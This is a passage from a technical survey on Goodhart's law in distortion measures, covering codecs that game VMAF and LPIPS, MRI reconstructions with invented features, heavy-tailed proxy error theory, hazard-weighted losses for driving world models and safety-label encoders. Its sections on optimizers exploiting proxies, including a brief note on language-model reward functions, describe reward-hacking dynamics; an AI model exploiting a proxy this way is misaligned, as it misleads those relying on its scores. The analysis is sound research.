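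Netflix revised the score again in June 2026. Fora Soft reports that VMAF v1 limits enhancement by default and drops VIF, which took a lot of computation. It adds measurements of colour errors, distracting artifacts such as blockiness, and banding, the visible steps that compression can leave in a smooth sky. The old version measured only brightness and could miss banding. Netflix fixed several known gaps with this revision, much as a designer would revise the proxy under Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second remedy. Fingscheidt and colleagues attacked the older NEG model, so their results don't show how well v1 would resist attack. Fora Soft advises checking important decisions based on the older NEG with real viewers, because its limit on enhancement blocks only one kind of manipulation.

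VMAF is still a useful measurement. Streaming Learning Center's *When Metrics Don't Mislead* describes a test of neural codecs in which VMAF and NEG had correlations of around 0.9 with viewers' ratings, the highest of the measures compared. Fingscheidt and colleagues wanted to train on NEG because it had matched human ratings well. That correlation holds for the errors codecs ordinarily make, but fine-tuning produced errors of a different kind.

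### A weakness for each measure

Other distortion measures share this problem with VMAF. In *High-Fidelity Generative Image Compression*, Mentzer, Toderici and colleagues (2020) observe that a learned codec exploits whatever weakness its training measure has. Squared error leads to blur, MS-SSIM can produce badly rendered text, and measures built from neural networks can produce checkerboard patterns. An engineer who knows the loss can often guess which artifacts will appear.

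Codecs entered in a competition or benchmark can inherit the weaknesses of its distortion measure. *Deep Perceptual Compression* (2019) points out that the measure used for evaluation determines the training loss, since a codec trained on that measure scores well on it and worse on others. Its examples include images with good scores but unreadable text.

Siniukov, Kulikov and Vatolin (2022), in *Applicability limitations of differentiable full-reference image-quality metrics*, tested how little it takes to inflate scores on newer measures. They trained a network with only 32,707 weights to alter any image just before JPEG compression so that the compressed result would score better. It improved scores by up to 36.8% on LPIPS and up to 34.5% on DISTS, a similar measure that also compares texture. Then 531 people compared ordinary compressed images with ones altered before compression.

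| Measure | Average gain in the viewing test | Altered image scored better | People chose the altered image |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 12.7% | 90.0% | 32.2% |
| DISTS | 5.2% | 73.8% | 22.4% |
| VIF | 12.5% | 76.3% | 1.3% |

PSNR and the original SSIM exposed the altered images best, although neither predicts human judgement well enough to replace the newer measures. DISTS failed to expose images altered for LPIPS, possibly because the two have similar structures. Mixing several measures in a loss therefore protects a codec only to the extent that their weaknesses differ.

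When they do differ, hard optimization can bring real improvements. *What Matters in Practical Learned Image Compression* (Tatwawadi, Rahimzadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes a codec built for phones at Apple. A realism loss alone produced artifacts and invented detail, so the team combined it with squared error, LPIPS and MS-SSIM, which kept the codec from exploiting the weaknesses of any one loss. They also added separate losses for two known faults, mismatched colours between image tiles and distorted text. In large viewing tests, the conventional codecs tested and the learned standard JPEG-AI needed 2.3 to 3 times as many bits as the new codec for the same perceived quality. Mentzer and colleagues also used a mixed loss, and viewers preferred their pictures to those of earlier methods that used more than twice the bits. No single measure would have predicted their viewers' full ranking.

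### Lesions in MRI scans

In medicine, a missing detail can be the one the scan was meant to find. A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scan goes faster if the scanner collects only a fraction of the usual measurements and a neural network fills in the rest. Researchers often score the result with SSIM, which compares the local brightness, contrast and structure of two images.

*Advancing machine learning for MR image reconstruction with an open competition* (2020) shows scans reconstructed by the top four entries in each category of the 2019 fastMRI challenge. In one case, the full scan showed a subtle bony growth that was not visible in any of the reconstructions made from a quarter of the usual measurements. In another, a tear in a knee's meniscus was hard to see in all of the reconstructions made from an eighth.

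The next year's entries also included images with false features, and these received high SSIM scores, according to *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction* (2020). Its published version describes two methods that added a few nonexistent blood vessels. Some radiologists thought the eightfold-accelerated images might not be acceptable for clinical use. False features can also hide disease. The review *Deep learning for accelerated and robust MRI reconstruction* recounts that the organizers noticed abnormal structures turning into normal-looking ones.

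A lesion takes up little of a scan, so losing it barely changes the similarity score. According to *Complexities of deep learning-based undersampled MR image reconstruction*, it is plausible that when a reconstruction reaches 95% similarity, the disease lies in the remaining 5%. In *Assessing deep learning reconstruction for faster prostate MRI*, a study of 306 scans, a neural network achieved higher structural similarity (SSIM) than a simple reconstruction from the same measurements, with 0.78 versus 0.68 at fourfold acceleration and 0.67 versus 0.51 at eightfold. Diagnostic performance was still diminished at both speeds.

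These studies are weaker evidence for Goodhart's law than the video results. A faster scan collects less data, so some lesions may have been lost at the scanner, before any distortion measure was applied. The high scores show that SSIM failed to detect the losses, but they don't show that training on SSIM caused them. Older methods have trouble too. *Deep Learning-Based Reconstruction for Cardiac MRI* cites work in which neural networks missed small changes such as tumours, but also a comparison in which a classical method was even more prone to such problems than the networks.

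The problem was still open in 2024, when the review called invented features a critical concern and described a pressing need for techniques against them. The 2020 organizers had already changed part of the evaluation by asking radiologists to rank images on how well they showed disease instead of on general quality.

### Four ways a proxy fails

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms that call for different remedies.

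*Regressional* failure comes from noise in the benchmark score. If the score is the sum of an encoder's true quality and an independent error, the top scorer probably has both high quality and an error in its favor. When quality and error are Gaussian with equal variance, the winner's expected quality is only half as far above average as its score. An engineer who picks the best of 60 encoders on a test set of 16 runs should expect its true quality to be lower than its score, but will still usually get a better encoder than one picked at random.

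In *extremal* failure, the proxy tracks the goal over the ordinary range but not outside it. Fingscheidt and colleagues' decoder is an example. They describe the result as an attack on the score, but ordinary training, without an attacker, was enough to make the decoder produce pictures unlike any that Netflix's viewers had rated.

*Causal* failure happens when someone changes the proxy in a way that does not affect the goal. Among ordinary copies of a film, those with more contrast at the edges have usually lost less detail, but a sharpening filter adds contrast without restoring any detail. Hara and Suzuki's cube-stacking robot may be another case, because a better readout of the hand's position did not make it stack more cubes.

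*Adversarial* failure involves other people with their own goals. Siniukov and colleagues warn that codec developers can build preprocessing into their products to rank higher in comparisons. A supplier of pretrained encoders could likewise act as an adversary by tuning an encoder to a buyer's published safety benchmark.

### When errors have heavy tails

The damage from selection depends on how often very large errors occur. Suppose an engineer compares encoders whose true quality follows a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and picks the one with the best benchmark score. In one case, the benchmark's errors are Gaussian with the same standard deviation. In the other, they follow a power law: the chance of an error above $t$ is $1/t^2$ for any $t$ above 1. The table gives the winner's expected true quality, in standard deviations above the average encoder.

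| Encoders compared | Gaussian errors | Power-law errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 0.003 |

A wider search always finds a better encoder when the measure's errors are Gaussian, but not when they follow a power law. In that case, the largest error among a thousand candidates is typically above 30, while the best true quality is only about 3, so the error determines which encoder is selected, and a wider search does worse than a narrow one.

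El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove general results of this kind in *On Goodhart's Law, with an Application to Value Alignment*. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimization of the proxy is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful, and show that the tail of the error, meaning the gap between proxy and goal, determines which form applies. Both papers on the subject that came before or alongside theirs mostly assumed that the goal and the error are independent. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop this assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's Law*. When goal and error both have light tails, dependence between them does not change the nature of the effect, but they construct an example with heavy-tailed error in which over-optimization occurs.

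A common precaution is to keep the optimized system close to a trusted one, as measured by KL divergence. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this can fail when the error has a heavy tail. Suppose a robot's trusted policy produces, once in $10^{12}$ attempts, a plan whose proxy score is wrong by a million. A new policy that does this once in 1,000 attempts, and otherwise behaves as before, gains about 1,000 in average proxy score. Its KL divergence from the old policy is only 0.02 nats, and its true performance need not improve. The paper also proves that when errors are light-tailed, loosening the KL limit improves true performance. The language-model reward functions it tested appeared to have light tails.

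There is some reason to expect heavier tails for hazards. Most missed blocks only scuff a bumper, but a few injure someone. Instability can also produce a power law directly. In Toso and colleagues' two-variable system, the hidden error grows by a quarter at every step. If a bystander or an emergency switch has a 20% chance of stopping the robot at each step, the chance that the error reaches a given multiple of its starting value is inversely proportional to that multiple, because $0.8=1/1.25$. The error grows a thousandfold in about one run in a thousand, and the average growth over all runs is infinite. Real harm has limits, because a robot that has fallen over cannot fall further, but an average over test runs is a poor guide to a distribution like this one.

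The theorems require both a heavy-tailed cost and large errors that raise the proxy. If encoders that drop the block score no better on average distortion than those that keep it, choosing the encoder with the best score does not change the risk, however bad a collision would be. In the warehouse, dropping the block and using the bits elsewhere does improve the ideal coder's score, but it reduces total distortion by only about 0.3%.

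### Training, selection and planning

A gain that small affects the three main sources of pressure on a distortion measure differently. In training, an optimizer can follow a tiny but consistent slope in the loss over many thousands of steps. The video and image results are direct evidence that training exploits weaknesses in a measure, and Fingscheidt and colleagues' fine-tuned encoders show that this happens when the encoder itself is trained. For robots, there is direct evidence that encoders omit things their loss undervalues, such as the steered ball in Zhu and colleagues' scenes. Expecting a robot's encoder to lose more hazards the longer it trains goes beyond this evidence, and better training may just as well help it learn rare hazards.

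Choosing among finished encoders by benchmark optimizes the measure less hard, since engineers usually compare only a handful of candidates. A 0.3% difference would often be indistinguishable from noise. Selection can still go wrong when the benchmark has a large, systematic weakness. In Li's libaom comparison, for example, choosing by ordinary VMAF would have favored the setting that scored lower on NEG. Wu and colleagues' comparison of VA-VAE with UniTok is another example. Both comparisons concern pictures, and neither measured harm to anyone.

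The planner searches after the encoder has fixed the latent, and its search can be far more intense, with many candidate action sequences at every step. The closest parallel in video is the genetic algorithm that searched for filter settings that scored well on VMAF, a fixed metric, much as a planner searches for actions that score well on a fixed latent distance. Suppose a block lies on the shortest route across the warehouse and the encoder has left it out of the latent. If one in ten of the routes the planner might sample runs into the block, picking one at random gives a 10% chance of collision. As the planner samples more routes and keeps the one that looks shortest, its choice approaches the straight line and a collision becomes almost certain.

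That argument rests on analogy and arithmetic. Zhu and colleagues' planner almost always failed with the standard encoder, which shows that search fails when the latent lacks what the task needs. But a planner can fail without exploiting anything. A direct test would hold the encoder and predictor fixed, give the planner more and more candidates, and record the latent distance and the number of collisions. If the distance kept falling while collisions rose, the planner would be exploiting the latent distance as the fine-tuned decoder exploited NEG.

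## Weighting hazards in the training loss

If an engineer knows that the encoder drops the warehouse block, the obvious remedy is to make that error cost more. A training loss adds up many small errors $e_i$, and a hazard weight multiplies some of them before the addition:

$$L=\sum_i w_i\,e_i$$

Setting every $w_i$ to 1 gives the ordinary loss. The engineer can give larger weights to image regions, object classes or outcomes, and each option requires different information about the training data.

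### Regions, classes and outcomes

A region weight needs a mask that shows which pixels of each training image matter. Designers of image codecs call this region-of-interest coding. In *Customizable ROI-Based Deep Image Compression* (2025), the user controls a mask $m$, and the distortion is

$$D=\|(x-\hat x)\otimes m\|_2,$$

where $\otimes$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The norm squares each product, so a mask value of 0.1 cuts the weight of the squared error there to one-hundredth. *ROI-based Deep Image Compression with Implicit Bit Allocation* (2025) computes separate errors for foreground and background and penalizes the foreground error more heavily. Nobody has to draw the masks by hand in *SEEC* (2025), which takes them from a segmentation network, but such a network marks only the kinds of object it has learned to find.

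*Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier detectors whose training put extra weight on vulnerable road users such as pedestrians. Weighting by class requires a class label for each object, which many driving datasets already include, so it often needs no new labelling. However, it gives a pedestrian walking away on the far pavement the same weight as one stepping off the kerb.

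An outcome weight depends on what an error leads to, such as a collision or a change in the planner's action. This kind of weight is closest to what the designer cares about, but computing it requires recordings of bad outcomes or a planner that can run during training.

### Which network the weight trains

A weight affects only the parameters that its loss trains. The region-weighted codecs train their encoders on the weighted error, so the encoders learn to allocate more bits to the marked region. Many world models instead use a frozen, pretrained encoder and train only a predictor on its latents. A weight in the predictor's loss can improve predictions of what the latents already contain, but it cannot add information that the encoder left out.

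The video encoder of the driving model *GAIA-2* (2025) trains on pixel errors, a perceptual loss, a term that matches the features of a pretrained network, and a KL term. None of these terms gives hazards extra weight, so an encoder-level hazard weight would have to be added to this loss.

*AutoWorld* (2026), a traffic simulator that learns from laser scans, weights its loss only after encoding. When it trains the predictor, it corrects for the car's own motion and gives more weight to places that change between occupied and empty. The method needs no object labels, but a stationary block gets no extra weight. *RiskWorld* (2026) ends its training with several losses on collision predictions and a balanced sample of dangerous events. By then its representation is frozen, and these losses adjust only one later module.

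### A world model trained on crashes

Recorded driving contains few collisions, and even its dangerous moments almost always end safely because the drivers reacted in time. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) argues that world models trained on such data learn to predict safe endings. To correct this, researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison built what they call a neutral world model. They combined nuScenes, a dataset of ordinary city driving, with dashcam videos of real accidents, and added a region weight to the loss.

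A pretrained autoencoder turns each frame of 512 by 320 pixels into four channels on a grid of 64 by 40, which is 48 times fewer numbers. The researchers never retrain it. In the first stage of training, they fine-tune a pretrained video generator on its latents, with equal weight on every location. In the second stage they freeze the generator and train an attached network that takes in the car's planned path and, when available, boxes around other road users. The weight enters only in this second stage:

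$$W_{t,c,i,j}=1+q_t\,\bar A_{t,c,i,j}$$

The weight multiplies the squared error of the latent value at frame $t$, channel $c$ and grid position $(i,j)$. The 1 keeps the ordinary loss in place everywhere. $\bar A$ measures how strongly that latent value responds to the boxes. To compute it, the researchers encode a mask of the boxes and an empty mask, square the difference between the two latents, and scale the result so that its squares add up to 1 in each channel over the whole clip. The switch $q_t$ is 1 if the network receives the boxes for frame $t$ and 0 otherwise.

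This scaling keeps the extra weight small. If the boxes cover $n$ positions equally over the clip, the weight at each position rises by only $1/\sqrt n$. A pedestrian who fills 10 grid positions in each of 25 frames gets a weight of about 1.06, and a truck that fills 400 gets 1.01. If both appear in the same clip, they share the scaling, and the pedestrian's weight also drops to 1.01. The autoencoder's real response is uneven, but at most 100 of the 64,000 values in a channel can have a weight of 1.1 or more, whatever the response's shape. In the warehouse, the ideal coder needed a weight of 1.7, and the encoder that ranks directions by variance needed 125. Those thresholds apply to encoders, not predictors, but they give a sense of scale.

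The researchers compared the model with two earlier driving world models, Vista and GEM.

| Test | Neutral world model | Vista | GEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision predicted 0.5 s before a real crash (100 scenes) | 86% | 9% | 12% |
| Collision predicted in safe clips from the accident dataset (50 clips) | 8% | 2% | 2% |
| Driving score of the chosen path (200 scenes) | 0.783 | 0.637 | – |
| Correct choice before a dummy crosses (30 frames) | 90% | 100% | – |
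| Correct choice while the dummy crosses (30 frames) | 100% | 30% | – |

In the crash test, each model received one camera frame and the car's actual path, with no information about how anyone else would move. People who did not know which model had made each video judged whether it showed a collision. In nearly two-thirds of the scenes, the videos from Vista and GEM showed no crash because either the camera car left its specified path or the relative motion stopped before the gap closed; sometimes the other vehicle vanished.

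The safe clips came from the same dashcam dataset, so a model that had only learned to associate dashcam footage with crashes would have done badly on them. With 50 clips, 8% is four clips and 2% is one. On 100 nuScenes clips, no model exceeded 1%.

#### Choosing between two paths

To choose an action, the world model generates one future for each candidate path, and a reward function scores the result:

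$$R=S\cdot\frac{5\,T+5\,P+2\,C}{12}$$

$T$ measures how long the car keeps a safe distance from others, $P$ rewards appropriate progress and $C$ rewards smooth driving. The factor $S$ is 1 unless the generated video shows another road user within half a metre. If it does, $S$ is at most 0.5, and the earlier this happens, the lower $S$ is.

The driving scores come from NAVSIM, a benchmark based on recorded drives. The researchers picked 200 scenes in which one driving policy scored above 0.9 and another below 0.2. Always choosing the better path would score 0.959, and choosing at random would score between 0.48 and 0.58. The neutral world model's score of 0.783 therefore implies that it led to the better path about four times in five, compared with about three in five for Vista.

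In the last test, a safety operator drove a van towards a pedestrian dummy on a cart in six trials. The world models judged recorded frames afterwards, choosing between the path the operator took and an alternative. The neutral model made three mistakes, each time choosing to brake in the last frame before the dummy started to cross. When Vista made mistakes during the crossing, it chose to keep driving. The neutral model takes about 23 seconds to generate each clip, which is too slow for use in a moving vehicle.

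### Separating the weight from the data

These results are good evidence that a world model can learn to predict crashes, but weak evidence that the weight was responsible. After the researchers balanced the clips by type of manoeuvre, 41% of the training samples showed crashes. Raising the share of crashes from almost nothing to 41% has the effect of a large hazard weight, as extra frames of the warehouse block do. The video generator also learned from the crash videos in the first stage, which weighted every location equally.

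The switch $q_t$ gives another reason for doubt, because it turns off the extra weight in frames where the network receives no boxes. In the crash and action-selection tests, the network received no future boxes. The weighted loss may still have helped indirectly, because the network uses the same parameters with or without boxes, but it did not directly train the behaviour that these tests measured.

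The researchers also trained a version without the weighted loss. They gave both versions boxes that moved along edited paths in 158 nuScenes scenes and measured how closely the generated road users followed them. The weighted version followed the boxes better, especially for pedestrians, which fits the formula's larger bonus for small regions. The researchers report no crash-prediction or action-selection results for the unweighted version. A direct test would repeat the crash test on the same clips with $W$ set to 1 everywhere. Comparisons with Vista and GEM cannot isolate the weight's effect, because both differ from the neutral model in other ways too.

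The weight could not restore details that the frozen autoencoder had dropped, because the network's input and training target are both latents from that autoencoder. $\bar A$ marks where a distant cyclist's box is in the loss, but it adds no information to the target.

### Weights that reach the perception network

Liao and colleagues tested a weight in a system that learns perception and planning together, so the weight can also change what the earlier layers extract from the camera images. The weight concerns how accurately the system locates objects. If a detector places a truck slightly too far away, the planner may drive into it, while the opposite error mostly costs time. Their loss, EC-IoU, measures the overlap between the predicted and the true box, and gives each point of the true box the weight

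$$\left(\frac{\text{distance from the car to the box's centre}}{\text{distance from the car to the point}}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

For a box that extends from 8 to 12 metres ahead, the near edge counts 2.25 times as much as the far edge when $\alpha=2$ and about five times when $\alpha=4$.

They added this loss to SparseDrive, an existing driving model, and averaged the results of ten training runs on nuScenes. The collision rate of the planned paths fell from 0.111% to 0.086% with $\alpha=2$ and to 0.078% with $\alpha=4$. With $\alpha=4$, the standard detection score fell from 52.4% to 51.5%, tracking accuracy fell from 37.0% to 36.2%, and the planned paths were a centimetre further from those of human drivers.

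This is the most direct evidence that a safety weight in perception can reduce collisions, but part of the gain may come from adding an overlap term to the loss rather than from weighting it. The original SparseDrive loss had no such term, and Liao and colleagues did not test one with $\alpha=0$, which would weight every point of the true box equally. The further drop in collisions from $\alpha=2$ to $\alpha=4$ suggests that the weight itself matters. However, it acts on the position of a box and does not raise the penalty for failing to detect an object.

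Qin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing End-to-End Autonomous Driving with Risk Semantic Distillaion from VLM*, use a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, to give a risk score to each important object in a training image. The driving model then has to reproduce a map of these scores from its internal bird's-eye view of the scene. The error in this map is added to the training loss, which gives more weight to features that reveal risky objects.

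On the Bench2Drive dataset, the collision indicator for three-second paths fell from 0.00296 to 0.00227. The average path error rose from 1.48 to 1.53 metres at three seconds but fell at one and two seconds. Object detection also improved. In a simulator where the model's actions affected what happened next, the success rate rose from 17% to 28%, but that test used only ten short routes and models trained on a small part of the data.

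*TaskSense* (Islam and Huber, 2026) applies the weight even earlier. Its world model, a modified DreamerV3, multiplies the image by an attention map before encoding it, and the decoder learns to reconstruct only the masked image. One loss term keeps the map sparse, and another makes the robot's last action predictable from the encoded features. The model matched DreamerV3 on standard control tasks and outperformed it when the background contained distractions.

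However, the attention map tracks what matters for control rather than what is dangerous. As with Toso and colleagues' action reconstruction, training does little to keep a stationary block visible. The map also depends on the previous latent rather than the current image, so if something suddenly appears in a dimmed part of the image, the map cannot respond to it in that frame.

### Weights taken from the planner

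An engineer can judge each error by how much it would change the planner's action, rather than deciding in advance which objects matter. Researchers first used this idea to evaluate perception. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) scores detected objects by their influence on the planner, and *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation* (2021) gives more weight to prediction errors about road users who affect the car's plan.

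McAllister, Wulfe and colleagues (2022), in *Control-Aware Prediction Objectives for Autonomous Driving*, moved such weights into training. Their network predicts where pedestrians will walk, and a controller slows the car if a predicted path crosses the road ahead. For each pedestrian in a recorded scene, they replace the true path with ten sampled alternatives, one at a time, and run the controller on each. The pedestrian's weight is the largest resulting change in the control signal:

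$$w_n=\max_k\,\|\mathbf u-\hat{\mathbf u}_n^k\|_1$$

A pedestrian behind the car gets a weight near zero. One who might step out in front gets a high weight, even if they cross the road in only one of the ten samples. The method needs no gradients from the controller, so it works with hand-written driving software.

They compared several ways of setting the weight in 100 simulated drives each, and made pedestrians cross more often than in training.

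| What training rewarded | Collisions | Average prediction error | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate paths, equal weights | 11 | 2.09 m | 10.0 m/s |
| Accurate paths, weighted by the largest change in control | 1 | 2.14 m | 9.5 m/s |
| Accurate paths, weighted by the average change in control | 7 | 2.29 m | 8.9 m/s |
| Accurate paths, weighted by the controller's gradient at the predicted path | 4 | 1.98 m | 9.5 m/s |
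| Accurate paths, weighted by the controller's gradient at the true path | 9 | 2.00 m | 9.7 m/s |
| Correct control only | 14 | 3.48 m | 10.5 m/s |

The best version made slightly worse predictions on average than the unweighted one, but its errors occurred where they did less harm. It also drove more slowly, but lower speed alone does not explain the result, because the version with seven collisions was slower still. The predictor in this study received the pedestrians' past positions instead of camera images, so the weights could not affect what an image encoder keeps.

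A planner can also be used to find where an object would matter before one is detected. In *Check Your Blind Spots*, Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) first run a detector on a low-resolution image. They then place a hypothetical vehicle at many points on the road and check whether the planner's action would change. They rerun the detector at high resolution only at the points where it would change and on the detected objects that justify the current action, and they repeat the process until nothing new needs checking.

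On three driving datasets, this method led to the same action as processing the whole frame at high resolution in 97.5% to 98.7% of frames, using 22% to 27% of the pixels. It found 41% to 75% of the objects that required braking but that low-resolution detection missed. The method allocates computation across the frame while the car is driving and leaves the training loss unchanged. Its map of sensitive places could also be used to weight regions when training an encoder, but Pham Cong and colleagues did not test that.

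### What the weight costs

With a fixed bit budget, storing one region in more detail leaves less detail for the others. Suppose a region accounts for a fraction $f$ of the components an encoder stores, and every component gets some bits. By the reverse water-filling formula, multiplying the region's weight by $w$ raises the background error by a factor of $w^{f}$ and lowers the region's error by a factor of $w^{1-f}$. With a weight of 100 on a tenth of the components, the background error rises by a factor of 1.6 and the region's error falls by a factor of 63. If the region is half of the components, both factors are 10. Weighting a few small hazards therefore adds little background error, but each hazard added to the list reduces the benefit for those already on it.

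The codecs have the same drawback. *ROI-based Deep Image Compression with Implicit Bit Allocation* reports substantial loss of information in the background, and *Region-Adaptive Generative Compression with Spatially Varying Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that earlier region-weighted codecs often degrade it significantly. To make the background look better, the first adds perceptual and style losses, and the second generates realistic content there. *SEEC* can go further, storing the region exactly and filling in the background with samples from a learned distribution. This may be a good tradeoff for a photograph, but for a robot it means that plausible invented content can replace any hazard outside the mask.

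False alarms are a second problem. Suppose one clip in 1,000 is heading for a crash, and a model matches the neutral world model by predicting 86% of real collisions and falsely predicting a collision in 8% of the other clips. It would predict about 93 false collisions for every real one it caught. If the false-collision rate were 1%, the highest that any of the three models reached on nuScenes, it would predict about 12. If the car brakes at each prediction, these false alarms can harm its passengers and the traffic behind it.

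A weight that follows the planner can shift the balance the other way. Pham Cong and colleagues' method caused unnecessary braking less often than the full high-resolution detector, but it caught 2.0 to 4.2 percentage points fewer of the situations that required braking.

The results also depend on details that might seem minor to an engineer. In McAllister and colleagues' study, using the average change in control instead of the largest raised the number of collisions from one to seven. With a basic prompt, Qin and colleagues' vision-language model gave risk scores that differed from the reference scores by 0.45 on a normalized scale. The difference fell to 0.15 after they improved the prompt, supplied the objects' positions and asked the model to reason about risk. An engineer who used the basic prompt would have trained the driving model on a considerably different ranking of dangers.

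Planner-based weights also work best for the planner that produced them. When Pham Cong and colleagues switched to a controller that follows a curved path, the regions chosen for the old straight-path controller no longer fitted well. Recomputing them for the new controller raised its braking score by 4 to 12 points. Their method can recompute the regions in every frame, but an encoder trained with such weights might need retraining if the planner changed.

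## Training on safety labels, jointly or in a separate encoder

A hazard weight multiplies an error that the loss already measures. Safety labels, which record whether an action ended in harm, let a designer replace that error with a different one. The loss then penalizes the encoder for giving two situations the same latent only when one is safe and the other is not. The block's size in pixels no longer affects its weight, and the encoder can give all views of a clear floor the same latent, whatever the lighting.

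The usual penalty is cross-entropy. A classifier reads the latent and outputs a probability of harm, and the loss is $-\log_2$ of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. Suppose 16.8% of the situations that share a latent are hazards. The best single output is 16.8%, so the loss is 2.57 bits for each hazard and 0.27 for each safe situation, or 0.65 on average. If the encoder separates the hazards from the rest, the loss falls to zero, while separating bright floors from dark ones leaves it at 0.65. This is the distortion measure Tishby and colleagues derived, with the safety label as the variable the latent has to predict.

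The outcome also depends on the action, since a robot facing the block is safe if it brakes and in danger if it drives on. The encoder therefore has to separate two situations if any action in the training data is safe in one and harmful in the other.

A yes-or-no safety label doesn't distinguish safe states near danger from safe states far from it. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) uses a finer target, a probability distribution over the distance to unsafe states. In its example, the distribution peaks at a distance of 1 for one position and 3 for another, so confusing the two increases the training loss even though neither is unsafe yet.

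### A maze with one movable block

Mootz and colleagues compared three ways of using safety labels in their simulated maze, where the latent held almost no information about a visible block. A planner steers a ball through a U-shaped corridor of seven open cells, and in each episode a block fills a random one. The encoders receive two consecutive 64-by-64-pixel camera images and the ball's position and velocity as numbers, but only the images show the block.

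Each action consists of five pushes, and the safety filter can replace it with braking. An action is a hazard if it makes the ball touch the block or a wall, during the pushes or while the ball brakes afterwards. The data came from 3,000 episodes of 60 random actions, and 16.8% of the actions were hazards. Mootz and colleagues used 1,600 episodes for training, 400 for choosing settings, 600 for calibration and 400 for testing. They trained every model on an earlier version of the labels, which ignored contact during the pushes, but tested them all on the final version.

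The three designs differ in where the labels enter:

- **Add-on classifier.** The world model trains without labels, using Toso and colleagues' losses for latent prediction and action reconstruction. A classifier then learns to predict the label from the model's 192-number latent and the proposed action.
- **Joint training.** The same world model gets a label predictor, whose cross-entropy loss joins the other losses with a weight of one. *SafeDreamer* (2023) has a similar structure, with a safety-cost term beside the terms for images and rewards.
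- **Separate encoder.** The world model stays unchanged, and a second encoder trains on the safety labels and a related target, the brake time. Its latent has 20 numbers: 16 image features and the ball's position and velocity.

The planner always uses the original world model, so only the filter's input changes.

### The overlap measure

A filter that reads only the latent must treat all states with the same latent alike, but recorded data rarely contain two identical latents. Mootz and colleagues therefore group similar latents into 100 clusters and similar actions into nine bins. Each pairing of a cluster with a bin is a cell, and the overlap is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains at least one hazard.

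Suppose the data fill four cells:

| Cell | Safe actions | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 1 |
| C | 20 | 9 |
| D | 10 | 0 |

Cells B and C contain hazards and also hold 50 of the 100 safe actions, so the overlap is 50%. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse both B and C to avoid accepting any recorded hazard, so it also refuses those 50 safe actions. It can accept A and D, so it need not refuse any others.

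The same argument works for any number of cells. If cell $j$ contains $a_j$ safe actions and $b_j$ hazards, a filter of this kind that misses nothing must refuse every cell with $b_j\ge1$. Its share of refused safe actions is therefore at least

$$\frac{\sum_{j:\,b_j\ge 1}a_j}{\sum_j a_j},$$

which is the overlap. The filter that refuses exactly these cells reaches the bound.

The measure is strict, because a single hazard in cell B makes 30 safe actions count as overlap. A filter allowed to miss one hazard in ten would accept B and refuse only 20 safe actions. The overlap also depends on cell size. It is 100% with one cell for everything and zero with a separate cell for every recorded action. The measure can therefore rank latents only at the same resolution and on the same data.

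The overlap also depends on distance, because the clusters group latents that are close together. A latent that stores the block as a very small variation can have a high overlap even if a good classifier could still find the block. Mootz and colleagues also trained the same small classifier on each latent, and its decisions can differ within a cell.

### What each latent kept

The table shows the results after Mootz and colleagues calibrated each classifier to accept about 2% of hazards. It gives the overlap as a range over three random clusterings.

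| Design | Overlap | Scene pairs in one cell | Block hazards accepted | Safe actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add-on classifier | 96–97% | 100% | 15.3% | 30.2% |
| Joint training | 94–96% | 98% | 11.6% | 31.8% |
| Separate encoder | 44–46% | 9% | 2.9% | 16.1% |

The separate encoder also had the lowest overlap at 50 clusters (52–54%) and at 200 (37%). Joint training had slightly lower overlap than the unchanged world model at 100 and 200 clusters, but not at 50.

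The scene pairs directly test whether a latent encodes the block's position. The two scenes in a pair have the same ball position, velocity and action, but the block is in a different place, which makes the action hazardous in one scene and safe in the other. Mootz and colleagues drew 600 such pairs. A filter separates a pair if it refuses the action in the hazardous scene and accepts it in the safe one.

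The add-on classifier separated none of the pairs. It refused both actions in 484 pairs and accepted both in 116. The joint model's filter separated 10%, and the separate encoder's filter separated 86%. The distances between latents follow the same ranking. As a percentage of the typical distance between scenes from different pairs, the distance between the two scenes of a pair was about 0.001% in the original latent, 1.1% after joint training and 88% in the separate encoder's latent. Joint training therefore made the block's trace about 900 times larger, but still small.

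The refusal rates are harder to interpret, because they also depend on how easily a small classifier can use its input. When Mootz and colleagues gave the same classifier the full state, including the block's position, it refused 25.9% of safe actions, more than with the separate encoder's latent. With only the ball's position and velocity, it refused 55.6%. It refused far fewer with the original latent, even though that latent contained little information about the block, so the latent must have made the danger from the walls easier to predict. The separate encoder's advantage in refusals may partly have the same cause.

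Its advantage disappears when the filters are allowed to miss more hazards. When they could miss up to 20%, all three refused about 4% of safe actions.

### How a filter can meet the bound and miss the block

All three filters accepted between 1.8% and 2.1% of hazards overall, in line with the 2% target. The calibration guarantees this even for a poor classifier. Mootz and colleagues took one hazard from each of the 598 calibration episodes that contained a suitable one, and set the threshold at the 11th-lowest danger score. If a new hazard comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to take any of the 599 places in the ranking. It therefore has at most an 11 in 599 chance, or 1.8%, of falling below the threshold.

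That argument concerns hazards as a whole, and most of them involved walls. Suppose the block causes 100 of 1,000 hazards and walls cause the other 900. At the measured rates, the add-on classifier would miss about 15 block hazards and three wall hazards, or about 18 in total. The separate encoder's filter would miss about three block hazards and 18 wall hazards. Both filters meet the target, but the add-on classifier is about 50 times as likely to miss a block hazard as a wall hazard.

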